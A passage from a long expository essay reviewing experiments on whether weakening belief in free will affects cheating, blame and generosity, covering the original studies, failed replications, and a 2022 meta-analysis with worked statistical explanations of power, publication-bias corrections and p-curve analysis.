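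The purpose of the third study was harder to guess, because its texts looked like popular science articles and never mentioned free will, morality or responsibility. Of the 88 students, one group read about brain-imaging research, including the experiment in which Chun Siong Soon and his colleagues predicted button presses from earlier brain activity. The other group read about nuclear power and headache remedies. Students who read the brain articles gave a shorter average sentence (3.10 versus 3.83 on the same scale, d = 0.45) and rated the killer less blameworthy (5.48 versus 6.03 out of 7, d = 0.52). The manipulation check just missed significance (p = .07).

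Readers of the brain articles still blamed the man a great deal, as P. F. Strawson would have expected. But the results also supported the sceptics' more modest prediction that people would judge wrongdoers less harshly on reflection. A statistical analysis suggested that the articles led to shorter sentences partly by reducing blame.

In the fourth study, students judged a similar case on the first and last days of a ten-week course. Average sentences fell from 3.41 to 2.91 in a neuroscience class and from 3.32 to 3.08 in a geography class. Only the neuroscience class's drop was statistically significant, and Shariff and colleagues concluded that learning about the brain had made the students less retributive. But that conclusion requires the neuroscience class's drop to be reliably larger than the geography class's, and a direct comparison found no evidence that it was (p = .64). Students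 who felt they had learned more about the brain did become more lenient, though their grades made no difference. These figures are from the paper as first published, before a one-page correction (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2018, *Corrigendum*).

These studies also bear on the excuse explanation. A student who lets a computer do her arithmetic benefits from believing that nobody is to blame, but she has nothing to gain from shortening a fictional killer's sentence. Shariff and colleagues therefore argue that disbelief can weaken belief in moral responsibility itself, not just excuse selfishness. The argument is sound as far as motives go, and it suggests that the hoped-for benefit and the feared harm could have the same source, since a person who blames a killer less may also blame herself less.

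### Warnings to the public

Vohs and Schooler drew a lesson for society from their experiments with 30 students and envelopes of coins. If determinist messages make unethical behaviour more likely, they wrote, "insulating the public against this danger becomes imperative". They noted that the share of American students who admitted using a cheat sheet in an exam had risen from 34% in 1969 to 68% in 1989, and that between the 1960s and the 1990s people had become much less likely to think they controlled what happened to them. They raised the "ominous possibility" that declining belief in free will was contributing to the rise in cheating.

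Two trends that move together for a few decades are very weak evidence that one causes the other. And a person can believe that luck or powerful people decide how her life turns out without doubting that she has free will. Vohs and Schooler were more careful elsewhere in the paper. They noted that they had studied only minor dishonesty, that a determinist outlook might encourage compassion for the mentally ill and discourage retribution, and that their findings did not show whether free will exists.

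Baumeister went further in In-Mind's *Free Will in Social Psychology*, listing aggression, unhelpfulness and "mindless conformity" among the "disturbing effects" of disbelief. He added that, for readers who think free will is unreal, the studies suggest why society supports a false belief in it. This is close to Smilansky's illusionism, but it draws on experiments. Shariff and colleagues were more hopeful. They thought belief in free will might help motivate good behaviour and burdensome but necessary punishment, but that a society without this belief could keep the practical benefits of punishment and avoid some of the suffering that retribution causes.

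## The replication attempts, 2013 to 2024

The warnings to the public rested partly on an experiment with 30 students, and other psychologists soon tried to repeat it. Most found no increase in cheating, and several could not change what people believed about free will.

An experiment with 15 people in each group can reliably detect only very large effects. If each group has n people, the standard error of d is roughly √(2/n), which is 0.37 when n = 15. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold for significance, plus 0.84 so that bad luck pulls the result back below the threshold only one time in five. The smallest effect that meets this standard is

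d = 2.8 × √(2/15) = 1.02,

or about one standard deviation. That is two and a half times the gap between the two groups of customers in Brno.

Vohs and Schooler's result (d = 0.88) was not necessarily a fluke. But if the true effect was 0.2, an experiment of this size would reach significance only about one time in twelve. When it did, the measured effect would be at least 0.75, because smaller effects aren't significant with so few people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 reliably takes about 390 people in each group.

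### Zwaan's two attempts

In early 2013 the Dutch psychologist Rolf Zwaan and his students repeated the experiment as part of a course. He thought they might well get the same result. Their 150 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants read the same Crick passages as the students in the original experiment, heard the same story about a computer fault and did the same kind of sums.

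The anti-free-will passage did not weaken belief in free will. Its readers scored 25.90, against 25.11 in the control group. They cheated slightly less, letting 4.53 answers appear on average, against 5.97 (p = .158). Both groups cheated far less than the students in the original study.

Readers of Zwaan's blog objected that nobody would believe in a programming fault in an online study, and about half the participants did say they hadn't believed in it. Zwaan found no effect among the participants who had believed in it. He also pointed out that people answered the questions about free will before they heard about the fault, so doubting it can't explain why the passage failed to change their beliefs. Other readers suspected that online workers were distracted or had seen too many similar experiments. Zwaan replied that most participants said they were in a quiet room and read the passages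 at a normal speed, and that those who hadn't guessed the study's purpose showed no effect either.

He could not rule out a difference in population. Vohs told him that the original participants were students at the University of Utah, about half of them active Mormons, which the 2008 paper doesn't mention. Free will is important in Mormon teaching, so these students may have reacted more strongly to an attack on it.

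Zwaan's group then ran the experiment in a laboratory with 60 people. This time those who read the anti-free-will passage cheated slightly more (3.77 answers against 2.93, d = 0.23, p = .380). The online result also works out at d = 0.23, but in the opposite direction. If the passage had little or no effect, one would expect small chance differences either way. Zwaan leaned towards thinking the original result was a false positive, though a small effect would not have surprised him. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original, rejected his paper on the replications.

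### The original authors try again

Vohs and Schooler also got mixed results in several new experiments on cheating and helping, which they and their colleagues describe in a 2014 chapter.

At the University of Minnesota, 59 people read one of five texts and then rolled dice in a task where they could cheat. Those who read statements supporting free will cheated slightly less than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Statements against free will made no clear difference, although they had produced the whole effect in 2008. In another Minnesota experiment, with 45 people, an accomplice pretended to be confused and asked for help while the researchers secretly timed how long each participant helped. A news article denying free will reduced belief in free will but had no effect on helping. With three groups of about 15 people, the experiment could again have detected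 only a very large effect.

The team at Santa Barbara used larger online samples. They told 184 people to work on anagrams for ten minutes but gave them a button to end the task early. Those who had read an essay against free will by the biologist Jerry Coyne stopped significantly sooner. This is the clearest positive result in the chapter, but people who stop early may be discouraged or bored rather than dishonest. The space-bar task had the same weakness. In a later study, 414 people guessed the outcomes of coin flips and then reported, for money, whether they had been right. Reading the Crick passage did not significantly increase false claims.

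Schooler and colleagues offered several explanations for their null results: some of the new texts were weaker than the Crick passage, some samples were too small, and online workers might have expected full payment whatever they reported. They also found that the passage changed beliefs more when participants thought the reading and the later tasks belonged to separate studies. They still believed in the general effect on cheating, and cited two successful replications that Trager, Vallacher and Sherman reported in 2013.

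### The Open Science Collaboration

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a project with 270 authors, published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Only 36% of the attempts to reproduce a significant result succeeded. Vohs and Schooler's paper was the most cited in the project at the time.

Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla, who carried out this replication, had planned to repeat the dollar-coin experiment because the project's rule was to start from the last study in a paper. They switched to the space-bar experiment after learning from the original authors that the effect in the coin experiment was smaller than the paper had reported. According to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 136)* (2018), they tested 58 people and found no significant difference in cheating (t(56) = 0.77, p = .44). They also found no change in belief.

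If the true effect had been as large as 0.88, a study of this size would have detected it about nine times in ten. The result is therefore good evidence against an effect that large, but not against one of 0.2 or 0.3.

### Stealing a dollar

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) ran a larger test, reported in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*. In their first study, 1,080 online participants read either 15 statements against free will or 15 neutral ones and rewrote them in their own words. The researchers then told 363 of them they could anonymously take up to a dollar from another worker, who could not retaliate.

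This measures dishonesty better than the original tasks did, because nobody could steal just by forgetting to press a key and the researchers knew what each person had taken. The statements also changed what people said they believed. Agreement with "I have free will" was 66.8 out of 100 after the statements against it and 82.6 after the neutral ones (d = 0.64), although a longer questionnaire showed a much smaller change (d = 0.21). Yet the two groups stole about the same amount (d = 0.08, 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.29). The printed p-value of .94 must be a mistake, since the reported t of 0.77 gives about .44, but neither value is evidence of an effect.

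The remaining participants judged a worker who had supposedly stolen 80 cents. Some said how much they blamed the thief, and others decided how much to deduct from the thief's pay. The statements had no significant effect on blame (d = 0.06) or punishment (d = 0.13). Both confidence intervals end below 0.35, and Shariff and colleagues had found much larger effects on prison sentences. The results may be compatible, because Shariff's students had no reason except retribution to punish the killer they judged, whereas people who fine a petty thief may want to discourage theft.

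In case the statements were the wrong kind of challenge, Monroe and colleagues approached 275 people on a public beach in Rhode Island and gave most of them one of six short arguments. These appealed to genes and environment, brain scanning, Crick's claims, determinism, a supercomputer that predicts the future, and destiny. One comparison group read a claim supporting free will, and another read no claim. Everyone then judged a person who had behaved badly. None of the six arguments changed how much participants blamed this person or how wrong they thought the behaviour was.

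This study is weaker than the first because each group had only about 34 people and the researchers did not ask whether the arguments had changed anyone's own belief in free will. 92% of the participants were certain that the wrongdoer had been capable of choosing, so the beachgoers who read about a supercomputer may not have believed what they read.

Monroe and colleagues think the general belief in free will matters so little because people blame someone based on whether that particular person had a choice, not on whether people in general have free will. To test this, they showed 191 students a video of a woman who ends up with her partner's ten dollars. In one version she chooses to take the money, and in the other a die roll determines the outcome. The students blamed her much more when she had chosen. Reading statements against free will lowered their agreement with "I have free will"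 about as much as it had online, but had no significant effect on blame (p = .11). This fits P. F. Strawson's view that people excuse someone because of facts about her and her situation, not because of a general theory.

### Giving to charity

Baumeister and his colleagues reported in 2009 that people who read statements against free will said they were less willing to help. Harms, Liket and colleagues (2017), in *Free to help?*, measured what people did with real money. They asked 108 American online workers to read a magazine article, either about evidence from neuroscience against free will or about sustainable energy. The participants then made 24 quick choices, each between two ways to split money with a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa. The researchers paid out one choice, picked at random.

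The article lowered belief in free will by 8.9 points out of 100, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and religion. It had no significant effect on how often people chose the more generous option. The estimated drop was 1.6 percentage points, or 5.8 after similar adjustments, with a standard error of about 6 for both estimates.

Harms and colleagues then analysed religious and non-religious people separately. The article reduced generous choices by 21 percentage points among the 53 non-religious people, a statistically significant drop. Among religious people, generous choices rose by 9 points, but this change was not significant. The researchers suggest that religious people feel more strongly that one ought to help the poor, and that this norm protects them from the article's effect.

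As with Shariff's neuroscience and geography classes, what matters is whether the two effects differ from each other. The paper doesn't compare them directly, but its figures allow a rough calculation. The effects differ by about 30 points, with a standard error of

√(8.7² + 8.7²) = 12.3,

so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and p is about .01. That is better than many subgroup findings can manage.

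There are still good reasons not to rely on it. The researchers had predicted only that the effect might vary in a diverse sample, without saying for whom. They had also recorded sex, age and social status, and anyone who divides a sample in two by each of four characteristics gets eight subgroups to test. If the article had no effect on anybody, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

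1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34.

Even if Harms and colleagues tested only religion, they compared very few non-religious people. By chance, one group had more of them than the other, but the paper's text and table differ on which. If the table is right, as the totals suggest, the 21-point drop comes from comparing about 21 people who read the article on free will with 32 who read about energy. It is reasonable to test in a larger study whether atheists give less when they doubt free will, but this result is not yet a reason to think they do.

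### Five larger studies

*Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), by Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, was the most persistent attempt to replicate the cheating effect. Some of them may have welcomed a null result, since Thomas Nadelhoffer had earlier argued for telling the public the truth about free will and his co-authors included the sceptic Neil Levy. But they preregistered four of their five studies, which limits how far their hopes could have influenced the analysis.

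The studies used Vohs and Schooler's texts, with American participants from Mechanical Turk. In three of the studies, participants also took a 15-question test of verbal and logical reasoning with pencil and paper. They then saw the correct answers and reported their own scores, knowing that ten high scorers would receive a $10 bonus. If the texts encourage cheating, those who read them should have reported higher scores than the control group.

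| Study | People | Anti-free-will text | Change in belief, in standard deviations | Average score reported, anti-free-will and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 15 statements, 30 seconds each | +0.23 | No test |
| 2 | 283 | Crick passage | −0.01 | 9.52 and 10.34 (p = .06) |
| 3 | 268 | Crick passage, followed at once by the test | −0.17 | 9.78 and 10.08 (p = .44) |
| 4 | 804 | 15 statements, one minute each | −0.13 | No test |
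| 5 | 982 | 15 statements | −0.15 | 9.88 and 10.11 (p = .29) |

Each study corrected a possible fault in an earlier one. After the second, the researchers worried that the passage's effect might have worn off while people filled out the long questionnaire about free will, so in the third they gave the test before the questionnaire. After the third, they gave people a full minute for each statement, as in 2008, and recruited many more participants.

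Only the last two studies lowered belief significantly, and both changes were smaller than 0.2, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth caring about. Answers to a single question about having free will changed more, by 0.43 in the fourth study and 0.29 in the fifth. In all three tests, people who had read a text against free will reported slightly *lower* scores.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues call the fifth study compelling evidence that weakening people's belief does not make them cheat more. It is strong evidence about the text, since the 95% confidence interval allows for an increase of at most about a fifth of a question. It is weaker evidence about disbelief. Suppose the correlation of −.53 that Vohs and Schooler found between belief and cheating was entirely causal. Lowering belief by 0.15 standard deviations would then increase cheating by only

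0.15 × 0.53 = 0.08

standard deviations, and even 982 people can reliably detect only about 0.18. Someone who has lost her belief in free will altogether might behave differently from someone whose questionnaire score has moved a little.

Unlike Vohs and Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues had no group whose answers the experimenter marked, so nobody knows how much participants cheated in either condition.

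### Which defences did Many Labs 5 test?

Several of the failed replications had also failed the manipulation check, so supporters of the original finding could blame the Crick passage, which is hard to follow, or the questionnaire, which measured belief unreliably. *Many Labs 5*, in which Buttrick and colleagues (2020) returned to the space-bar experiment, tested both explanations.

They randomly assigned 621 people to one of two versions of the experiment. One closely followed the materials of Embley and colleagues. The other used an easier text and a better questionnaire. The new questionnaire was indeed more reliable, but the revisions made no difference to the outcome. With the two versions combined, the results were:

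| Outcome | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 0.064 | −0.087 to 0.22 |
| Cheating | 0.076 | −0.082 to 0.22 |

The original effect on cheating was 0.88, four times the upper end of this interval. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 remains possible. The easier text had also failed to change beliefs, so comparing people who read different texts could not by itself show what disbelief does. But participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat, whichever text they had read.

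FORRT's entry for Vohs and Schooler lists three failed replications and no successful ones. Two of them are reports from the same project, *Many Labs 5*, so they should not count as independent failures.

Comparing an easy text with a hard one does not answer the complaint about online samples. Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017), in *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, suggest that people may be less motivated online and recommend using these texts in a laboratory. But Zwaan's laboratory attempt also failed, as did the Minnesota experiment on helping, though both were small. Nadelhoffer and colleagues add that people usually come across scientific claims about free will on a computer at home. If the texts increase cheating only in a laboratory, there is little reason to protect the public from them.

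The separation between the reading and the cheating task doesn't explain the failures either. Nadelhoffer and colleagues learned from Vohs and Schooler that the original participants had been told the two tasks were unrelated experiments, a detail the original paper didn't report. They told participants the same thing in their second and third studies, but still didn't replicate the effect. The objection that the texts are too weak is more plausible, because none of these studies clearly changed people's beliefs by much. Monroe and colleagues found a large change, but they measured it with a single question. However, this objection also counts against the original experiment, which used the same texts.

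### An effect that did replicate

Genschow and colleagues studied how people explain what others do. People tend to attribute behaviour too much to character and too little to the situation, which psychologists call the correspondence bias. A customer who sees a waiter being rude may conclude that the waiter is a rude man, when he has been on his feet for ten hours. If belief in free will encourages people to see actions as coming from within the person, weakening that belief should reduce the bias.

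In one experiment, 164 people read either the anti-free-will Crick passage or the neutral one, then read four stories about someone's behaviour and rated how far the causes lay in the person and how far in the situation. Both groups rated the person higher than the situation, by 0.87 points after the anti-free-will passage and 1.39 points after the neutral one (d = 0.41). A preregistered repeat with 504 people found a smaller effect, with differences of 1.02 and 1.24 points (d = 0.19, p = .036). The anti-free-will passage also lowered belief in free will both times, by 0.43 and then 0.22 standard deviations.

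The two experiments differed in what changed. In the first, the anti-free-will group gave more weight to the situation. In the second, they gave slightly less weight to the person, a difference that just missed significance. Still, an independent team replicated the overall shift. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) asked 162 social scientists to bet on which of 41 online experiments from the same journal would replicate. They then repeated the 12 with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. Just over half of the replications succeeded, with effects averaging 45% of the original size. FORRT's entry for Genschow and colleagues' paper lists its replication among the successes.

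This finding is about judgement rather than conduct, since the participants rated the causes of other people's behaviour in short stories and had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. They had just read in the Crick passage that a person's decisions are the work of nerve cells, so giving less weight to a person's character is close to repeating what they had read. A demand effect is also possible.

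A person who cheated because of the passage would also have to apply its claim to herself, remember it when she was tempted, and treat it as a reason to take the money. The ratings measured none of this. Someone who has read Crick might well explain the Brno customer's behaviour by her lack of money and the busy waiter, and still give back the extra 100 crowns if she found them in her own change.

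## All the experiments pooled, 2022

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Counting successes against failures would give an experiment with 30 people the same weight as one with 900. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2023; published online in June 2022) is a meta-analysis of the experiments on belief in free will. Its seven authors included Jonathan Schooler, who had run the first cheating experiments with Kathleen Vohs, and several others who had published positive results, so any bias they had was probably towards finding effects.

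The team searched three databases for experiments published between January 2008 and July 2019, and looked through papers that cited Vohs and Schooler. They also asked for unpublished data by writing to researchers in the field and posting on mailing lists and Twitter. To qualify, an experiment had to involve healthy adults, be designed to change their belief in free will or determinism, and provide enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Of the 145 experiments that qualified, 95 were unpublished, including some student theses.

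The unpublished experiments had slightly more people per group than the published ones (96 against 85 on average), and a larger share of them used an established questionnaire (74% against 53%). Both are reasons not to dismiss them as too weak to publish.

### Texts change beliefs, but not by much

On average, the anti-free-will material lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35) and raised belief in determinism by 0.17 (0.09 to 0.24). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the anti-free-will material would have the weaker belief in free will about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the material had no effect. In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, the students' belief in free will changed about four times as much, by roughly 1.2 standard deviations.

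Beliefs changed more in published experiments than in unpublished ones, both for free will (0.51 against 0.23) and for determinism (0.30 against 0.12). But the unpublished experiments alone still showed a significant change in both beliefs, so selective publication doesn't explain the whole effect.

The results also varied much more than chance would produce. Genschow and colleagues looked for the reasons by comparing groups of experiments:

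| Feature of the experiment | Drop in belief in free will (g) |
|---|---|
| Participants read a text | 0.18 |
| Participants read a series of statements | 0.29 |
| Participants watched a video | 0.41 |
| Participants read a text and statements | 0.79 |
| Participants summarised or rewrote the material straight away | 0.46 |
| Participants did not have to reproduce it | 0.22 |
| Comparison group saw neutral material | 0.18 |
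| Comparison group saw material supporting free will | 0.42 |
| Participants came from the United States | 0.36 |
| Participants came from Europe | 0.19 |
| Laboratory | 0.29 |
| Online | 0.26 |

The figure of 0.79 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only eight experiments and all of them compared people who had read material against free will with people who had read material supporting it. Some of the gap may come from the second group's belief getting stronger. Among experiments with this kind of comparison, a text combined with statements still did better than either alone, but the overall difference between the four methods was no longer statistically significant (p = .060).

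The figure for neutral comparisons, 0.18, is more relevant to worries about popular books that deny free will. Results were also similar in the laboratory and online, which weakens one explanation for the failed replications, that these texts can't change people's beliefs when they read them at home.

The material changed other beliefs too. On one common questionnaire, belief in dualism fell by 0.29, about as much as belief in free will (0.25). On another, belief in fatalism rose by 0.13, while belief in free will fell by 0.12. That would be a problem even if the texts clearly changed behaviour. If someone stops helping others because she has become a fatalist, we can't learn from her behaviour what free will scepticism does to people who understand it. The change in dualism could matter too. A 2023 paper is titled *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*.

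### Behaviour, before any correction

For behaviour and judgement, the researchers first pooled every outcome they could classify as antisocial or prosocial, including cheating, refusing to help, prejudice, malicious envy and blaming victims. They then analysed the three outcomes that at least five experiments had measured. A positive number means more of the behaviour after the anti-free-will material.

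| Outcome | Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

Only the first result is statistically significant, and it averages outcomes that need not go together, such as cheating on arithmetic and prejudice. Because it includes the cheating experiments, the first two rows are not independent.

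*Many Labs 5* appeared too late for the main analysis. Adding its five experiments lowered the estimates to 0.29 for antisocial behaviour and 0.27 for cheating (p = .082).

### Small-study bias and how to correct for it

An average effect of 0.33 would be substantial, but the experiments may not be a fair sample of all those that people have run. With 22 people in each group, a measured effect has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant. If small experiments get published only when they are significant, the published ones will show large effects even if the true effect is zero.

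Researchers look for this pattern with a funnel plot, in which each experiment is a dot. Dots farther to the right show larger effects, and dots higher up show more precise experiments. If nothing is missing, the dots form an upside-down funnel, because small experiments scatter widely around the true effect. If small null results are missing, one of the lower corners of the funnel is empty.

Here is an invented example with four experiments:

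| Invented experiment | People per group | Standard error | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| B | 50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| C | 200 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| D | 800 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The simple average is 0.34, although the largest experiment found nothing. These four results lie exactly on a line:

d = 3 × (standard error) − 0.15.

Egger's test checks whether such a line slopes, as it does here. A correction called PET extends the line to a standard error of zero, the value for an infinitely large experiment. In this example, the corrected estimate is −0.15.

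That estimate is lower than any of the four results, and it depends on the line staying straight. A second correction, PEESE, uses the square of the standard error, which gives a curve that flattens out among the large experiments. Here the curve ends at about −0.01. When a correction overshoots zero like this, R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses* recommends setting the estimate to zero rather than treating it as evidence of an opposite effect. Genschow and colleagues followed the same rule.

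In the real data on antisocial behaviour, the slope was 3.01 (p = .004), and both corrections gave an effect of zero. They also gave zero for cheating, conformity and punishment. But the results for belief in free will showed no such slope (p = .565), and the corrected estimates, 0.33 and 0.31, were slightly larger than the original one.

The zeros look more exact than they are. Suppose the antisocial experiments had about 90 people in each group, roughly the average for the whole collection. Their typical standard error would be about 0.15, and a line with a slope of 3.01 that passes through the average effect would end at about

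0.33 − 3.01 × 0.15 = −0.12.

Taken literally, this would mean that denying free will makes people behave *better*. PET therefore probably overcorrected, and the reported zero means only that the data give no good reason to believe in an effect.

Some statisticians distrust these methods. Simonsohn (2017), in *PET-PEESE Is Not Like Homeopathy*, argues that the correction is harmful. According to *PET PEESE performance*, his simulations showed that it can be badly biased even when nobody has hidden any results, especially if many of the experiments are small. The research blog Data Colada objects that a funnel plot is valid only if researchers choose their sample sizes at random. This objection is serious here because researchers who had seen replications fail had good reason to expect a small effect and recruit more participants. If the early experiments also used more effective procedures,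 small studies would show larger effects even without any bias.

A less important problem, explained in *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments*, is that plotting d against its standard error can exaggerate the signs of publication bias, partly because the standard error increases slightly with d. But for Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, accounting for this raises the standard error only from 0.37 to 0.38, far too little to produce a slope of 3.

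There is evidence against a large effect even without the corrections. The unpublished experiments on antisocial behaviour had an average effect of 0.15, which was not significant (p = .279). The gap between published and unpublished experiments was not significant either (p = .095), so it is weaker evidence of bias than the two averages suggest. The best evidence against a large effect comes from the large replications, which found little or no effect.

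### The p-curve

Most outcomes, such as gratitude, risk-taking and the sense that life has meaning, were measured in too few experiments to average. The researchers therefore used p-curve analysis, a method that Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2013) developed for sets of statistically significant results.

If an effect doesn't exist, every p-value is equally likely, so about 20% of the results below .05 will be below .01 and about 20% will be between .04 and .05. If the effect is real, low values are more common. For experiments with a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, about 54% of the significant p-values will be below .01 and about 7% between .04 and .05. The method uses only significant results, so the number of unpublished null results doesn't affect it.

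Genschow and colleagues applied p-curve analysis to 49 experiments. The standard rule requires either a clear excess of low values among the p-values below .025 (p < .05), or a weaker excess both there and among all those below .05 (p < .10 for each). The experiments met the second condition, with p = .084 and p < .001. But the curve looked almost flat, and the set failed the test when the most significant result was removed. That result came from an experiment by Ching and Xu on how ideas about gender and the brain affect prejudice against transgender people, a topic only distantly related to free will.

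Other versions of the analysis gave mixed results. Some papers reported several relevant results, and when the researchers used the second instead of the first, the set passed even with the strongest result removed. The main analysis was inconclusive for the 23 experiments with a successful manipulation check. A further test did not show that the curve was too flat for even weak experiments on real effects. The researchers concluded that there was no clear evidence for or against downstream effects.

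Even a clear pass would have meant only that at least one of the 49 effects was real. The set already included a good candidate, from the two experiments in which Genschow and colleagues found that the Crick passage changes how people explain others' behaviour. An independent team later replicated that finding.

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, have since recommended against using the method. They object, among other things, that stronger evidence can weaken the verdict. For example, a result with p = .054 is excluded, but at .049 it would count and make the set look worse. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that this can happen, but found it in at most 2.8% of his simulations. He also recommends checking whether one extreme result has decided the outcome, which Genschow and colleagues did.

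The dispute over the p-curve's reliability matters little for free will, because the result is unclear even if the method is reliable. The result is also weaker than most. In the papers that Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed, 84% of p-curves found significant evidence of a real effect, but removing one experiment from the free-will set is enough to make its p-curve fail that test.

### Perhaps the texts had to work first

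Genschow and colleagues found no evidence that experiments whose texts failed to change belief had lowered the average and hidden a real downstream effect. Among the experiments on antisocial behaviour, the average effect was 0.30 in those with a successful manipulation check and 0.37 in the rest, which had either failed the check or not included one. The difference was not significant (p = .736), and the effect was smaller, not larger, in the experiments with a successful check.

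Taken alone, the cheating experiments give the explanation little support. The average effect was 0.94 in experiments with a successful check and 0.02 in the others, but the first group had only three experiments, and three of their four effect sizes came from Vohs and Schooler's original paper. The difference mostly reflects the fact that the original experiments found an effect and later ones did not.

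The comparison for antisocial behaviour is also crude. A check counted as successful if the change in belief was statistically significant, which depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the change. A tiny change can therefore pass in a large experiment while a moderate one fails in a small experiment. A better test would be whether experiments that changed belief more also changed behaviour more.

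### How large an effect should anyone have expected?

Suppose a text affects behaviour only by changing belief. The expected effect on behaviour is then the change in belief multiplied by a slope, which is how far behaviour moves, in standard deviations, when belief moves by one. A generous estimate of the slope is 0.53, the size of the correlation that Vohs and Schooler found between disbelief and cheating. The expected effect is

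0.29 × 0.53 = 0.154.

An experiment needs about 2 × (2.8/d)² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For an effect of 0.154, that is about 660. With a more cautious slope of 0.1, the expected effect falls to 0.029, and each group needs roughly 19,000 people.

| Change in belief | Slope | Expected effect on behaviour | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
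| 0.29 (all experiments) | 0.53 | 0.154 | about 660 |
| 0.18 (neutral comparison group) | 0.53 | 0.095 | about 1,700 |
| 0.29 (all experiments) | 0.10 | 0.029 | about 19,000 |
| 0.18 (neutral comparison group) | 0.10 | 0.018 | about 48,000 |

The experiments had about 90 people per group on average. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 or larger, and would detect even the average change in *belief* only about half the time. Pooling the experiments helps only to a limited extent because their results vary so much. The combined estimate for antisocial behaviour has a standard error of about 0.11, so the whole meta-analysis could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.3 or larger, and 0.3 is twice the largest prediction in the table.

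The calculation assumes, among other things, that the correlation is entirely causal. If something else, such as boredom, explains part of it, 0.53 is too high. It may be much too high even if the correlation is entirely causal. *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) quotes Rolf Zwaan as reporting a correlation of only .03 in his online replication.

The calculation also assumes that people's answers reflect their beliefs. If part of the change was a demand effect, belief changed by less than 0.29. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this, since a change over time disappeared once participants no longer connected the questionnaire with the earlier reading. An unreliable questionnaire would instead make both the change in belief and the correlation look smaller than they are,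 so the true effect on behaviour would be larger than the calculation suggests.

Genschow and colleagues similarly point to research on programmes that try to change people's intentions, where the effect on behaviour is about half the effect on intentions. Half of 0.29 is again about 0.15. This estimate is probably too high as well, because an intention to see a doctor is much more closely connected to seeing one than a view about free will is to returning money.

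### What the null result leaves open

Some readers have taken the meta-analysis to show more than it could. Why Evolution Is True's *A meta-analysis of many studies shows no long-term consequences* (2022) refers in its headline to the consequences of giving up belief in free will. Hardly anyone in these experiments gave it up, and a brief exposure followed by a task can't reveal long-term consequences. Nautilus' *Do we have free will* concludes that belief or disbelief doesn't seem to affect behaviour "in any way we might care about". Genschow and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their findings concern a single exposure to a view against free will, and that repeated messages might have important effects.

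The pooled evidence undermines Vohs and Schooler's 2008 warning that the public needs protection from determinist messages. If one text regularly made people cheat nearly a standard deviation more, the large experiments would have found it. The meta-analysis alone can't rule out an effect that large, because its interval for cheating reaches 0.91, but the interval in *Many Labs 5* stops at 0.22. The hope that such texts will make people less punitive has no better support. In a separate 2020 experiment, an anti-free-will text weakened professional judges' belief in free will but did not lead them to give lighter sentences.

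Critics have also asked whether the experiments tested the right thing. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* (2023) points out that a prediction about belief and behaviour can fail because of the assumptions that connect the theory to the experiment. Participants may not understand a text or be convinced by it, and the questionnaire may measure something other than belief in free will. These doubts are reasonable, but they apply equally to the successful experiments. If the Crick passage is too confusing to test the theory, then Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, which used the same passage, can't support the theory either.

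Genschow and colleagues suggest another reason for the null result. People with firm beliefs are the most likely to act on them, but also the hardest to persuade, so a short text may mainly change the opinions of people who never cared much about free will. Genschow's team recommends developing stronger and more specific methods, and other researchers have since tried online video games. Newer experiments with the existing methods have not produced good evidence for downstream effects. In *Automatic or controlled*, for instance, changing people's belief in free will had no substantial effect on their cognitive control. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer meta-analysis of these experiments.

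A weak link between belief and behaviour could still matter if belief changed a great deal. Suppose the slope is 0.1 for changes of any size. A single text that lowered belief by 0.29 standard deviations would reduce the share of Brno customers who return the extra money from 70% to just under 69%, a difference too small for a restaurant to notice. If those customers had become convinced sceptics, and their belief had fallen by two standard deviations, the share would drop to about 61%. Saul Smilansky's fears and the hopes of Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso concern this larger change, which these experiments hardly ever produced.

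## What the reading texts teach, and how long it lasts

Besides changing beliefs too little, the experiments may have changed the wrong ones. Free will sceptics such as Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso accept that people make choices, can resist temptation, and are influenced in what they do by thinking carefully, but a student may finish a text against free will believing none of this.

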